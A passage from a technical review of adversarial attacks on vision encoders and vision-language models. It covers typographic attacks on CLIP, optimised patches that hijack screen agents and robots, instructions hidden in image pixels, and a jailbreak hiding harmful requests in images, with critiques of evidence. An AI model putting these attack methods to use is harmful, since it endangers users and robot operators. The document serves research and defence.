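| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, only when active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 46.9 percentage points and a loss of up to 1 point in general accuracy. The 46.9-point gain is for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. That test has fewer than 200 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. Hufe and colleagues' results put the unmodified ViT-H at about 46% on the same collection, so the size of the gain depends partly on how researchers run the test.

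The 1% loss is an average over five encoders. With the clarity score, ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points on clean images. The last row of the table shows a version that intervenes only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. This version reduced the loss for ViT-bigG/14 to 0.4 points, but the researchers chose its threshold using labelled attack images.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether switching off any late heads would work as well. For each encoder, they drew 20 random sets of the same size from the late layers. On average, switching off these sets changed accuracy under attack by −5.1 to +7.9 points, compared with gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points for the heads chosen by clarity. It also reduced accuracy on clean images much more. But the best random sets came close to the chosen heads. For ViT-bigG/14, one gained 12.6 points, only 0.2 less than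 the chosen heads, perhaps because it included several of the heads that matter.

The dictionaries may be unnecessary when researchers can add their own words to images. A simpler score that ranks heads by gradients, without a dictionary, predicted the effect of switching off individual heads slightly better than the text attribution score did. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same group replaced the trained features with random directions and found suitable heads in under a minute per encoder. They also measured how often the attacks worked, meaning that CLIP gave the written word as its answer. On RTA-100, the intervention reduced this rate from between 31% and 46% to between 13% and 23%.

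### Small gains in complete vision-language models

These large gains are for CLIP used as a classifier, which bases its answer on the class token. Many vision-language models pass patch tokens to the language model instead, and Hufe and colleagues warned that those tokens would still encode the text.

Both studies by Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero for every token in complete models. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with misleading words. In the training-free study, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in Qwen3-VL, 1.5 to 1.7 in Gemma 3, and at most 0.2 in InternVL3.5. In the label-free study, even the easiest attacks reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 94.6% to 49.9%, and switching off the selected heads raised it only to 52.3%.

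In a separate run on the same Gemma model, muting random heads worked as well as muting selected ones on the easy and medium questions. Muting the selected heads was better only on the hard questions, by 0.9 points. These results don't suggest a narrow bottleneck like the one in CLIP's class token. The language model may pick up the word from the patches where it appears, then base its answer on it rather than on the object. In that case, muting a few heads near the end of the encoder would come too late to help much.

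### Embedding distance and attack success

Another way to study written words in an image is to measure how closely the image's vector matches the vector of the same text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested whether the distance between the two vectors predicts whether a complete model will follow written instructions. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images and asked four models to follow the instructions. GPT-4o judged an attack successful if the answer contained any information that could help with the request.

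They took the vectors from two separate embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, rather than from inside the models under attack. Each vector had length 1, so the distance $d$ between an image and its text depends only on their cosine similarity:

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

The researchers correlated the average distance between image and text vectors with attack success, first across twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels and then across ten versions of the image, such as rotated, blurred or low-contrast ones. A negative correlation means attacks work better when the vectors are closer.

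| Model under attack | JinaCLIP, font sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, font sizes | JinaCLIP, image versions | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, image versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.795 | −0.843 | −0.829 | −0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.725 | −0.812 | −0.893 | −0.880 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.714 | −0.899 | −0.805 | −0.987 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.799 | −0.934 | −0.717 | −0.965 |

All the correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level except the −0.628 for GPT-4o, which narrowly misses it (p = 0.052).

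These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is based on only ten or twelve averages and the smallest fonts strongly influence the font-size results. For Mistral, success rose from 15.0% at 6 pixels to 67.9% at 8 pixels, then stayed between 72% and 76% from 10 pixels upwards. Over the ten sizes from 10 to 28 pixels, the published averages give a JinaCLIP correlation of about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, −0.1 for Mistral, +0.2 for GPT-4o and +0.8 for Claude. The distance therefore seems to indicate mainly whether a model can read the text at all.

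A model that can read an instruction in an image may still not follow it. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the requests when they were given as ordinary text, but with at most 7.7% when they were given as images. For Claude, the rates were 46.6% and 21.6%. Qwen3-VL complied about equally often with both. The images contained only text on a white background, so the correlations don't show how words in one region affect a model's interpretation of the rest of a picture.

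### What carries over to optimised patches

None of these studies tested an optimised patch, and the changes they made were much larger than one input patch. In the edited ImageNet collection from the training-free study, the median edit noticeably changed 11.5% of the pixels, equal in area to about 23 of 196 patches.

The results support the view that a small share of CLIP's heads can decide the classification through what they carry from the patches to the class token. An optimised patch could exploit that too, but probably doesn't need the same heads. Written words work because CLIP has learned to read, whereas an attacker with access to gradients can search for pixels that act through any head. The ViTs that Lovisotto and colleagues fooled with a single patch were trained on object labels and presumably could barely read. Their most effective attack on ViT-B targeted the first layer,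 while CLIP's text heads are in the second half of the network.

An optimised patch might still activate some of the "text" heads without containing a word. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, their attribution score ranked the heads in almost the same order in ViT-B/16 and a similar order in ViT-H/14. The heads evidently respond to the look of writing, even when it spells nothing. In ViT-B/16, plain borders and solid rectangles also produced a useful ranking, so some of its text heads may attend to any conspicuous addition. Hufe and colleagues warn that an attacker could design inputs to draw more of these heads' attention to the patches.

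Dyslexify describes testing its defence against attacks optimised to get around it as impossible, because typographic attacks aren't differentiable. Choosing a word isn't differentiable, but an encoder with some heads switched off still has gradients with respect to its pixels, so a white-box attacker could optimise a patch against it. A simpler experiment would be to optimise a patch against the original CLIP, then compare the effect of switching off the text heads with that of switching off the same number of random heads. If the patch stopped working only when the text heads were off, it would depend on the same heads as written words.

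## Attacks on complete vision-language models through one image region

An attacker who controls only part of an image can control what some vision-language models write, or make a robot pick up the wrong object. Published attacks alter between a few percent and about a seventh of the image, which is far more than one input patch. It is hard to tell whether these attacks depend on the change spreading inside the encoder, because the language model usually receives the altered region's own tokens along with the others.

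### Screens, robots and infrared cameras

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that operate a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. Two other papers attack vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained to control robots. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents patches that cause robots to fail at their tasks. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make robots carry out a different task, chosen by the attacker. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a single patch, designed for infrared cameras, that a person can wear.

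| Study | Model | Region | Attacker's access | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | About 1/7 of the screenshot | All weights | Output matches the attacker's program exactly | 75–100% on new requests and screenshots |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 50×50 of 224×224 pixels (5%) | Encoder weights | Robot fails its task | Failure rises from 25.3% to 100% |
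| Huang and colleagues | MolmoAct, InstructVLA, GraspVLA | Varied; MolmoAct turned to the attacker's task above about 2.6% of the image | All weights | Robot completes the attacker's task | 52.5% on average |
| Hu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 13B, adapted to infrared | Square with sides 1/4 of the person's height | Encoder outputs, but no weights or gradients | Caption consistency, scored by GPT-5 from 0 to 100 | Score falls from 68.0 to 52.8 |

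Aichberger and colleagues put the altered region in a desktop background or in a picture on a social media page. They limited how much each pixel could change so the picture still looked normal. The attack succeeded only if the model correctly wrote every token of a malicious program, which was 33 or 52 tokens long. One program filled the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website.

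A region optimised for one user request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, and worked 31% to 100% of the time with new requests. It never worked on new screenshots, even when only the icon positions differed. A region optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots worked every time on new combinations if the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time if it sampled from the likely ones. The success rate fell to between 38% and 67% when the agent reached a new screenshot only after several steps of a task.

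In the study by Xu and colleagues, an optimised patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 100% in all four groups of simulated tasks. A square of random noise raised it to 46.7%, so part of the patch's effect may come from covering or cluttering the scene. Earlier attacks that used gradients from the whole of OpenVLA reached failure rates between 92% and 99.6%, so access to the language model gave the attacker no advantage here.

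Huang and colleagues attacked robot models that produce an intermediate plan before they move, such as a list of subtasks, a path, or a box around the object to grasp. Attacking both the plan and the movement succeeded 33.7% of the time on InstructVLA, 48.1% on MolmoAct and 75.8% on GraspVLA. Attacking the movement alone succeeded only 5.5% of the time on average, and random noise 1.6%. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, MolmoAct mostly did what the user asked, and at 2.6% the robot hardly moved. With still larger patches, MolmoAct increasingly followed the attacker.

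Huang and colleagues also printed patches for a real robot running GraspVLA. The user asked for a carrot, but the attack was meant to make the robot pick up a knife. With the patch uncovered on the table, the robot picked up the knife in 5 of 15 trials, although the patch corrupted at least one step of its planning in 13. When the patch was a tablecloth under other objects, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and a version disguised as an ordinary picture succeeded in 17 of 50.

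The 15.2-point fall in the infrared result is a drop in caption quality score, not a 15.2% increase in wrong captions. The same model's accuracy on questions about the images fell from 71.4% to 55.2%, again as judged by GPT-5. Three simpler patch designs in the same place lowered the caption score by only 4.1 to 6.9 points, so covering part of the person probably accounts for less than half of the drop.

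Hu and colleagues also tested CLIP classifiers, which are more informative about the global representation because they label an image from that vector alone. They searched for a patch pattern that pushed the vector away from the directions in which clean pictures of people normally vary. The patch made OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 label a person as something else in 94.3% of images, compared with at most 22.7% for the simpler designs, so it must have moved the vector a long way. On Meta's CLIP encoder of the same size, however, the success rate was only 34.3%.

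### The altered tokens could do all the work

LLaVA and OpenVLA pass a grid of visual tokens to the language model, while Llama 3.2 Vision reads image features through dedicated cross-attention layers, as *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. In both designs, the language model can attend directly to the altered region. That region's tokens could determine the output even if all the other tokens from the encoder stayed the same.

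A few findings are relevant to this question, but none settles it. Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches looked like robot arms. They suspect the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image. If the patch works as a picture of a second arm, the model could misjudge the arm's position from the altered tokens alone.

Their optimisation, however, rewarded spread. It maximised the average change over all 256 visual tokens, and a 50×50-pixel square overlaps at most 25 of OpenVLA's 14-pixel patches, so at least 231 tokens belong to patches whose pixels did not change. Changing those tokens would have been a good way to increase the average, but Xu and colleagues report only the robots' failure rates and some attention maps, not how far those tokens moved.

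The single-screenshot attack failed on new desktops, which shows that what surrounds the altered region matters. The encoder may have mixed the moved icons into the region's tokens and spoiled the pattern. But the agents also use a separate program that lists the elements on the screen as text, and this list changes with the screenshot. The change in text may have stopped the language model from producing the malicious program.

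### Replacing tokens after encoding

A direct test would encode the clean and attacked images separately, then combine their tokens before passing them to the language model. One combination takes the altered region's tokens from the clean image and all the others from the attacked image. If the attack still works, the changes that attention spread to the untouched patches are enough for it to succeed. The reverse combination takes only the altered region's tokens from the attacked image. If the attack works there, it doesn't need the encoder to spread changes to the other patches.

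| Clean region, attacked surroundings | Attacked region, clean surroundings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The changed surroundings carry the attack |
| Attack fails | Attack works | The altered region's own tokens carry it |
| Attack works | Attack works | Either is enough |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | The attack needs both |

Probabilities would be more informative than success or failure. Let $P_{\text{none}}$ and $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability of the attacker's output for the clean and the attacked image, and let $P_{\text{region}}$ and $P_{\text{rest}}$ be the probability when only the region's tokens, or only the others, come from the attacked image. The part of the effect that requires both is

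$$I = P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{region}} - P_{\text{rest}} + P_{\text{none}}.$$

Suppose the attacker's target output has a probability of 0.90 for the attacked image, 0.60 when only the region's tokens come from the attacked image, 0.10 when only the other tokens do, and 0 for the clean image. Of the 0.90 increase, the region's own tokens would account for 0.60, the surrounding tokens for 0.10, and the combination of the two for the remaining 0.20.

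The swap has to take place before the first layer of the language model, because attention there mixes information between the tokens again. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows how a later swap can miss part of the effect. It compared pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and replaced token representations inside the language model. Replacing all the image tokens preserved 97% to 101% of the effect in LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL, apparently because some visual information had already moved to the text tokens.

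A test that swaps tokens between the clean and altered images must count any token that overlaps the altered region as part of it. Qwen3-VL merges 2×2 blocks of patches, so the test must swap the whole block, along with the extra features from three depths of the encoder. Mixing tokens from two images may also confuse the language model, even without an attack. Repeating the test with a harmless patch of the same size would show how much of the change in output comes from the swap itself.

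No published study seems to have run this test on an attacked vision-language model or measured the changes in untouched patch tokens separately. The closest experiments used ordinary changes to images. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped the tokens at an object's position between two images, in both directions and layer by layer, in a vision transformer trained to count objects. *V-SEAM* (2025) edited objects, their attributes or their relations in a picture, then restored the edited region's tokens inside a vision-language model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced image tokens at different layers, using pairs of images that call for different answers.

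*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) used a simpler measure of local influence. It divided the image into a 7×7 grid, masked one cell at a time and measured how much the model's answer changed. The important cells differed between models. But masking happens before encoding, so the change can reach the language model through the masked cell's tokens or those of any other cell.

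Other networks provide some evidence. When Saha and colleagues restored the nose patch's token throughout a face-recognition network, most of the edit's effect on the identification remained. However, that network based its answer on the class token, so its final step couldn't use the nose patch's token separately. Lovisotto and colleagues swapped tokens in the detector DETR before its transformer layers had mixed them, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

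Another test would be to attack one input square of the Gemma 4 version that has no vision encoder. If this worked, it would show that such attacks do not always require spread inside an encoder. Comparing this version with other versions of Gemma 4 would be less conclusive, because they differ in more than the encoder.

### Attention in the language model

Several studies show that an attack redirects attention, but their maps come from the language model, after the encoder has finished. Attention there uses the same softmax and the same value and key routes, though the queries come mainly from the words of the question or the answer. These maps therefore show which visual tokens the words attend to, but not whether one image patch influenced another in the encoder.

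Xu and colleagues averaged the attention from words to image positions over all heads in OpenVLA. In the first layer, the words normally attended to the robot arm and other prominent objects. Random noise in the top left corner hardly changed this, but an adversarial patch in the same corner received most of the attention, and its share was still unusually large in the last layer. The first layer computes its attention weights before the language model has mixed information between tokens, so the patch's own tokens must have had keys that matched the words' queries. This makes the direct route plausible, although a large attention weight alone doesn't show that those tokens caused the failure.

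TRAP produced a different pattern in the 19th layer of MolmoAct. The user asked for an orange, and the attacker wanted the robot to take a can of cola. While the model wrote its plan, attention moved from the orange to the can, which the attack had not altered. The patch may have changed the can's tokens through the encoder, or it may have left them unchanged and altered the query of the word being generated. Swapping tokens after encoding would distinguish between these explanations.

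Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, changed the whole image slightly so that the model would give a fixed response, such as a refusal to help, whatever the user asked. As an ordinary attack took hold, some heads in the language model's middle layers came to favour image tokens over text tokens. When a new question broke this pattern, the model answered normally. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for keeping average attention to image tokens well above average attention to text tokens.

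| Model | Ordinary attack, original question (%) | Ordinary attack, unrelated questions (%) | Attention Hijacking, original question (%) | Attention Hijacking, unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 23.8 | 98.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8 | 3.5 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8 | 1.6 | 88.0 | 66.2 |

The improvement for InternVL-2.5 is particularly clear because both attacks worked about equally well on the original question. This result is stronger evidence than an attention map alone, since Wang and colleagues changed the attention and the response became more persistent. However, the complete method also adjusts the optimisation's step size, which may account for some of the gain. The attack also altered every patch before encoding, and its attention reward applied only to the language model, so it could have worked without any exchange between patches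 in the encoder.

### Attacks through the encoder alone

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, instead ignored the language model during optimisation. They changed whole images to move the vision encoder's output either away from its original value or towards that of another, randomly chosen image. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision, whose encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters.

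Each model then described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description had changed or matched the target. With changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 of 255 steps, the description no longer fitted the original in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. Even with larger changes, it matched the target in at most 47.1% of cases for Granite-Vision and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. An attacker who changes the encoder's output can therefore disrupt a complete model much more reliably than they can make it give a particular description.

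The region attacks divide similarly. Xu and colleagues used only the encoder and tried to make robots fail in any way. The attacks that produced an exact program or a particular robot movement used gradients from the complete model. Access to the language model lets an attacker optimise the output directly, but these studies attacked different systems, so the comparison doesn't prove that producing a chosen output requires that access.

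An attack's effect may also depend on which of the encoder's outputs it targets. *VEAttack* (2025) targets the patch tokens, arguing that attacks on CLIP's class token are inefficient against models that use patch tokens because they affect those tokens only indirectly. The infrared patch was made using an objective based on one vector per image and still lowered LLaVA's caption scores, so the indirect effect can be considerable. An objective aimed at the patch tokens might have lowered them further.

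### When the attacker lacks the model's weights

An attacker who can't inspect a model may optimise a patch on a related one and hope that it transfers. Patches meant to force an exact output transferred badly in tests by Aichberger and colleagues. They optimised one image region jointly for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and at least 92% of attempts succeeded on the versions whose results they reported. The region failed on a fourth version, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction training, even though the three included the instruction-trained model of the same size. The fourth model became slightly more likely to write the malicious program, but still didn't write it reliably.

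Companies often build robot models by training a public model on their own data, so attackers can practise on a closely related model. TRAP's success rate on MolmoAct fell from 48.1% to 18.4% when Huang and colleagues tested the patch on a version of the model that was trained differently. On InstructVLA it fell from 33.1% to 9.2% when the new version also received information about the robot's position. The models in each pair were very similar, so these results provide little evidence about transfer to an unrelated model.

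Xu and colleagues tested patches made using the base model that each robot model was trained from. The table gives failure rates averaged over four groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also have a camera on the robot's wrist, and the attack placed a separate patch in each camera's view.

| Model | No patch (%) | Random noise (%) | Patch from base model (%) | Patch from the model's own encoder (%) |
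|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 |

The transferred patch did much better than noise on OpenVLA, but only 4.5 points better on π0. An attacker without the final weights could therefore still cause many failures in some robot models, while in others an optimised patch would be little more effective than noise.

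*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tries to improve this kind of transfer by choosing a different target, the 256 projected tokens that the language model receives. OpenVLA's ancestor produces these tokens by running a DINOv2 and a SigLIP encoder side by side, joining their two vectors for each patch, and projecting the result into the language model's input space. OpenVLA inherits this part of the design. The attack targets the tokens after projection because the projection may remove a change to the encoders' output.

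Transfer between CLIP encoders was uneven in the infrared study. A patch optimised on OpenAI's encoder fooled that encoder 94.3% of the time, Meta's 51.2%, OpenCLIP's 14.5% and EVA-CLIP's 14.0%. The last two rates are lower than those of the simpler infrared patches in the main comparison. On Meta's encoder, the transferred patch succeeded more often than the one Hu and colleagues had optimised for it, which succeeded only 34.3% of the time. Their gradient-free search had evidently missed better patches, so the 34.3% rate is not good evidence that Meta's encoder is robust.

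## Hidden instructions in images: what the tests show

Some writers use self-attention to explain how an attacker could hide an instruction in an image. A few altered pixels change one patch, attention carries the change to the rest of the image, and the language model obeys a message that nobody can see. For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The change survives resizing and compression.
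2. It alters the patch tokens.
3. Attention spreads it to other tokens.
4. It moves the representation in a direction the attacker has chosen.
5. The language model acts on the result.

Earlier experiments leave little doubt that local changes can spread, but they used garish patches, widened noses or readable words, all much larger than a change that nobody notices. Spreading is also not enough to deliver a hidden instruction, because a change can reach every token in the encoder without meaning anything specific to the language model.

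### The claim in "Invisible Injections"

In *Invisible Injections*, Pathade (2025) explicitly argues that changes hidden in one patch can spread through self-attention, influence attention weights and so affect the global representation. Pathade supports this only with the standard attention formula. Pathade did not measure attention weights, patch tokens or image vectors, so the study's results concern only the models' answers.

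The experiments hid short prompts in photographs and documents. One method altered the lowest bits of selected colour values, another altered the frequency components of small blocks of pixels, and a third used a neural network to hide the prompt. A combined method split each prompt among these three methods.

| Hiding method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest bits | 18.9 |
| Frequency components | 22.7 |
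| Neural network | 31.8 |
| All three combined | 24.3 |

Pathade reports an overall success rate of 24.3%. This is almost exactly the average of the three methods' separate rates and well below the rate for the neural method alone, although Pathade attributes it to synergy between the methods. The success rate was 14.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.2% on GPT-4V, 18.3% on Gemini Pro Vision and 36.8% on the open model MiniGPT-4. Newer versions have long since replaced the three commercial models.

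The criterion for success was broad. Pathade used keywords and similarity of meaning to look for evidence that a model had processed the hidden prompt. Successes were graded on three levels, the lowest being a subtle influence that only careful analysis would reveal. Pathade doesn't report how many successes fell into each grade, so it's unclear how often a model carried out the hidden instruction. Harmless hidden prompts, which served as controls, had a success rate of 2.1%. This suggests that false positives were rare, although Pathade doesn't explain what counted as success for a harmless prompt.

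None of the methods confined the message to one patch. The lowest-bit method, for example, scattered it over pixels across the image. A 60-character instruction takes 480 bits, and about half of them will already match the image. If the other 240 fell at random on a 14×14 grid, they would change about 138 of the 196 patches before the first attention layer. The success rates therefore don't show what a change to one patch can do.

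Ordinary text written over the image succeeded only 8.2% of the time, about a third as often as the hidden messages. This is hard to explain, since vision-language models can read text. Pathade also claims to have used 12 datasets but names only six.

Pathade tested whether people could see the changes by showing 150 participants pairs of original and altered images. They picked out the altered image 54.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 57.0%). Pathade reports no significant difference from guessing (p = 0.089), but the interval excludes 50% and implies a p-value of about 0.003. So people probably did slightly better than chance, though they still missed most of the changes.

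### Surviving resizing and compression

A vision encoder rarely receives exactly the pixels that an attacker saved, because websites compress uploaded images and most models resize them. Li, Cheng and colleagues note in *Odysseus* that JPEG compression makes data in the lowest bits impossible to recover. Their own method uses a network trained to embed and extract messages.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods in *Stego Battlefield*, seven for hiding pictures and five for hiding text. They found it fairly easy to keep the altered image looking normal, but much harder to recover the payload intact. Strong compression on social media could destroy the payload, though training a hiding network on simulated compression prevented some of the loss. Hidden text could also be corrupted when it differed from the training text, because errors in individual bits accumulated.

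In these tests, a program or network built for the hiding method extracted the payload, not a vision-language model. Sun and colleagues also tested eight detectors of hidden data, which were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of images and hiding methods but much less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Pathade reports that 67.3% of attacks survived moderate JPEG compression and 38.9% survived simulated Instagram processing. After three rounds of compression, added noise and scaling, the lowest-bit method still succeeded 11.2% of the time, down from 18.9%. If processing had erased the message, the rate should have dropped close to the 2.1% for harmless prompts. Part of the message may have survived because the method sometimes used the lowest three bits of a colour value, or some of the measured success may never have depended on the message.

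Letters survive resizing much better than a message encoded in the pixels' lowest bits. When software shrinks an image, each new pixel is roughly an average of several old ones. The lowest bits of neighbouring pixels are mostly unrelated, so averaging cancels out much of the message. A letter's stroke shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and averaging preserves that shift.

### How much the lowest bits can change

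Suppose that the image reaches the encoder unaltered, and that an attacker has replaced the lowest bit of every colour value in one 16×16 patch. About half of the 768 values already had the right bit. The other 384 change by one brightness step, which is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch therefore moves by

$$\frac{\sqrt{384}}{255} \approx 0.077.$$

The largest possible change, from completely black to completely white, is $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, about 360 times as large.

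The patch's token changes only slightly as a result, so the change has little effect on attention through the patch's key. If the largest possible pixel change raised an attention logit by 8, and the effect were proportional, replacing the lowest bits would raise it by only about 0.02. An attention weight of 0.0051 would then rise to 0.0052. Layer normalisation could make the effect larger if the original token vector was very short, but there is no reason to expect the patch to suddenly dominate attention.

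A small change can still have a large effect if all the pixels push the model in the same direction. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) cites work by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of a single brightness step, optimised for the purpose, made models put web addresses of the attacker's choice in their captions. Their work shows that the small size of a lowest-bit change doesn't rule out an attack.

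When a message is encoded in the lowest bits of an image's colour values, a value changes only if its lowest bit differs from the corresponding bit of the message. The same instruction therefore alters different pixels in every photograph, so the change has no consistent direction and is close to random noise for the vision encoder.

For small changes, one direction of pixel movement pushes the model most strongly towards the hidden instruction. Replacing all the lowest bits in a 224×224 colour image acts like noise, moving the image by about 1.08 in total but typically only 0.0028 along that direction. An optimised change of the same total size could go entirely in that direction, almost 390 times as far. Attention can't make up for this, because it spreads the change without decoding the instruction in the bits.

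### Encoded bits need a decoder

To read a message hidden in the lowest bits of an image's colour values, a vision encoder would have to recover each bit, put them in order and convert groups of them into characters. The patch projection can't isolate the lowest bit, which switches between 0 and 1 at every brightness step, because it only multiplies and adds colour values. Any decoding would have to happen in later layers, and ordinary training doesn't reward it.

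Pathade's lowest-bit method adds another obstacle, because a secret key determines which pixels contain the message and in what order. Pathade doesn't describe giving this key to the models. Without it, even a model with access to every lowest bit would lack the information needed to put the message together. If the 18.9% success rate is accurate, something other than decoding probably caused it.

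The neural method has a similar gap. Pathade trained one network to hide messages and another to recover them, but the second network isn't part of the vision-language model. The published training objective rewards accurate recovery by that network, a natural-looking image and evasion of detectors. It has no term for the effect on a vision-language model. Pathade also says the training used features of the target models, without explaining how this was possible for commercial models with secret weights.

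The changes may have affected some answers by disturbing the image, without conveying the hidden instruction. Pathade reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image distortion, of 38.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3 brightness steps per colour value. Replacing every lowest bit in an image would cause a typical change of only 0.7 steps. A scoring method that counts subtle influence might include some answers changed by the larger disturbance as successes.

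### What decoded the message in the jailbreak study

*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success from hiding harmful requests in the lowest bits of images. Each image was sent with a harmless-looking text prompt. On one of the paper's three test collections, the attack succeeded on 91.2% of requests to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 95.1% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.9% to Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A request counted as a success if a judge model gave at least one of up to five attempts the worst possible safety score.

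The tests relied heavily on the text prompt, which gave instructions for decoding the hidden message and indicated what the task was about. The prompt could also include the message as a string of ones and zeros, for use if the model couldn't access the image. In one published reply, a version of InternVL stated that it had no direct access to the image file and would use the string instead. That model therefore received the request as encoded text, not through the hidden pixels.

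Another example is better evidence that a model might have extracted something from the image. GPT-4o first produced gibberish, but gave the correct word, "cat", once the prompt specified the message's exact length. The published prompt contains no bit string. However, "cat" is an easy three-letter word to guess, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether any of the systems could run code. A system that can run code could decode an image file with an ordinary program, without using its vision encoder.

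When Wang and colleagues removed both the special prompt and the hidden data, the attack's success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 95.1% to 4.0%. Because they removed both at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered. They could have tested whether the message in the pixels was necessary by sending the full text prompt with an unaltered image.

The study shows that commercial models could be made to answer an encoded request that they might have refused in plain language, but not that a vision encoder can read the lowest bits of an image.

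### Disrupting an answer and choosing one

An attacker can search directly for pixel changes that make a model produce the desired words, so these optimised changes don't need a decoder. In April 2026, Liu and Lao tested how often such changes produced a chosen phrase and how often they only disrupted the answer.

The researchers first optimised a single image to make several open models produce the target phrase in response to many questions. Another network then converted this image into a faint pattern, which the researchers added to ordinary photographs. The pattern could change each colour value by up to 16 brightness steps. The reported image quality implies a typical change of about 14 steps, so most changes were near the limit.

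Liu and Lao used seven target phrases, seven photographs and four vision-language models. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers. In each pair, a model answered the same question about the clean photograph and the altered one.

| Result | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer changed, according to a text comparison | 66.4 |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, according to a judge model | 46.6 |
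| Answer contained any trace of the target | 0.756 |
| Answer contained the target phrase, word for word or nearly so | 0.030 |

The last row represents only two answers. Even a "trace" could be very weak, such as the word "president" when the target was about an election. Disruption was almost 90 times as common as any sign of the chosen message. A study that counted every changed answer as a successful injection would report a much higher success rate from the same data.

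The overall figures combine very different models. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and its answers never changed. For the other models, the altered photographs changed more than 99% of answers, and about 1.1% of answers contained any trace of the target. Most of the successful injections used screenshots or documents, which normally contain text a model could copy.

Liu and Lao don't know why BLIP-2 was unaffected. They suggest that its lower image resolution and the Q-Former, which passes on only a few tokens, may have removed the pattern. They also consider problems with the optimisation and the second network as possible causes. Pathade reports a success rate of 28.4% on BLIP-2 with much smaller changes. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but it is surprising that a hidden message would influence BLIP-2 so often when a stronger, optimised pattern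 never changed its answer.

The low injection rate doesn't apply to every optimised attack. Liu and Lao acknowledge that the second network partly erased the target phrase when it converted the first image into a faint pattern. Attackers who had access to all of a model's weights and optimised a region of a screenshot directly could make the model write an exact program. VisInject is therefore more useful as a guide to measuring success than as evidence of the most an attacker can achieve. An altered answer shows that a change reached the language model, but the answer must contain the target content to show that the attacker controlled the effect.

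### Text too faint for people to notice

Reading text is the one way vision-language models have learned to decode messages in images. An attacker who writes an instruction in letters doesn't have to train the model on a code and only needs to make the letters faint enough for people to miss.

In March 2026, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues published *Image-based Prompt Injection*, which tested instructions hidden in images on GPT-4-turbo. They wrote instructions on ordinary photographs and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the instruction instead of describing the image. To make the text less noticeable, they matched its colour to the background in several ways.

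| Appearance of the text | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Bright purple, twelve different wordings | 73–100 |
| One colour close to the average of the surrounding region | Up to 41, or 64 with wording adapted to the photograph |
| Colour matched separately for each letter | Up to 19 in one region, or 25 across several |
| Blended into the photograph pixel by pixel | Up to 10 |

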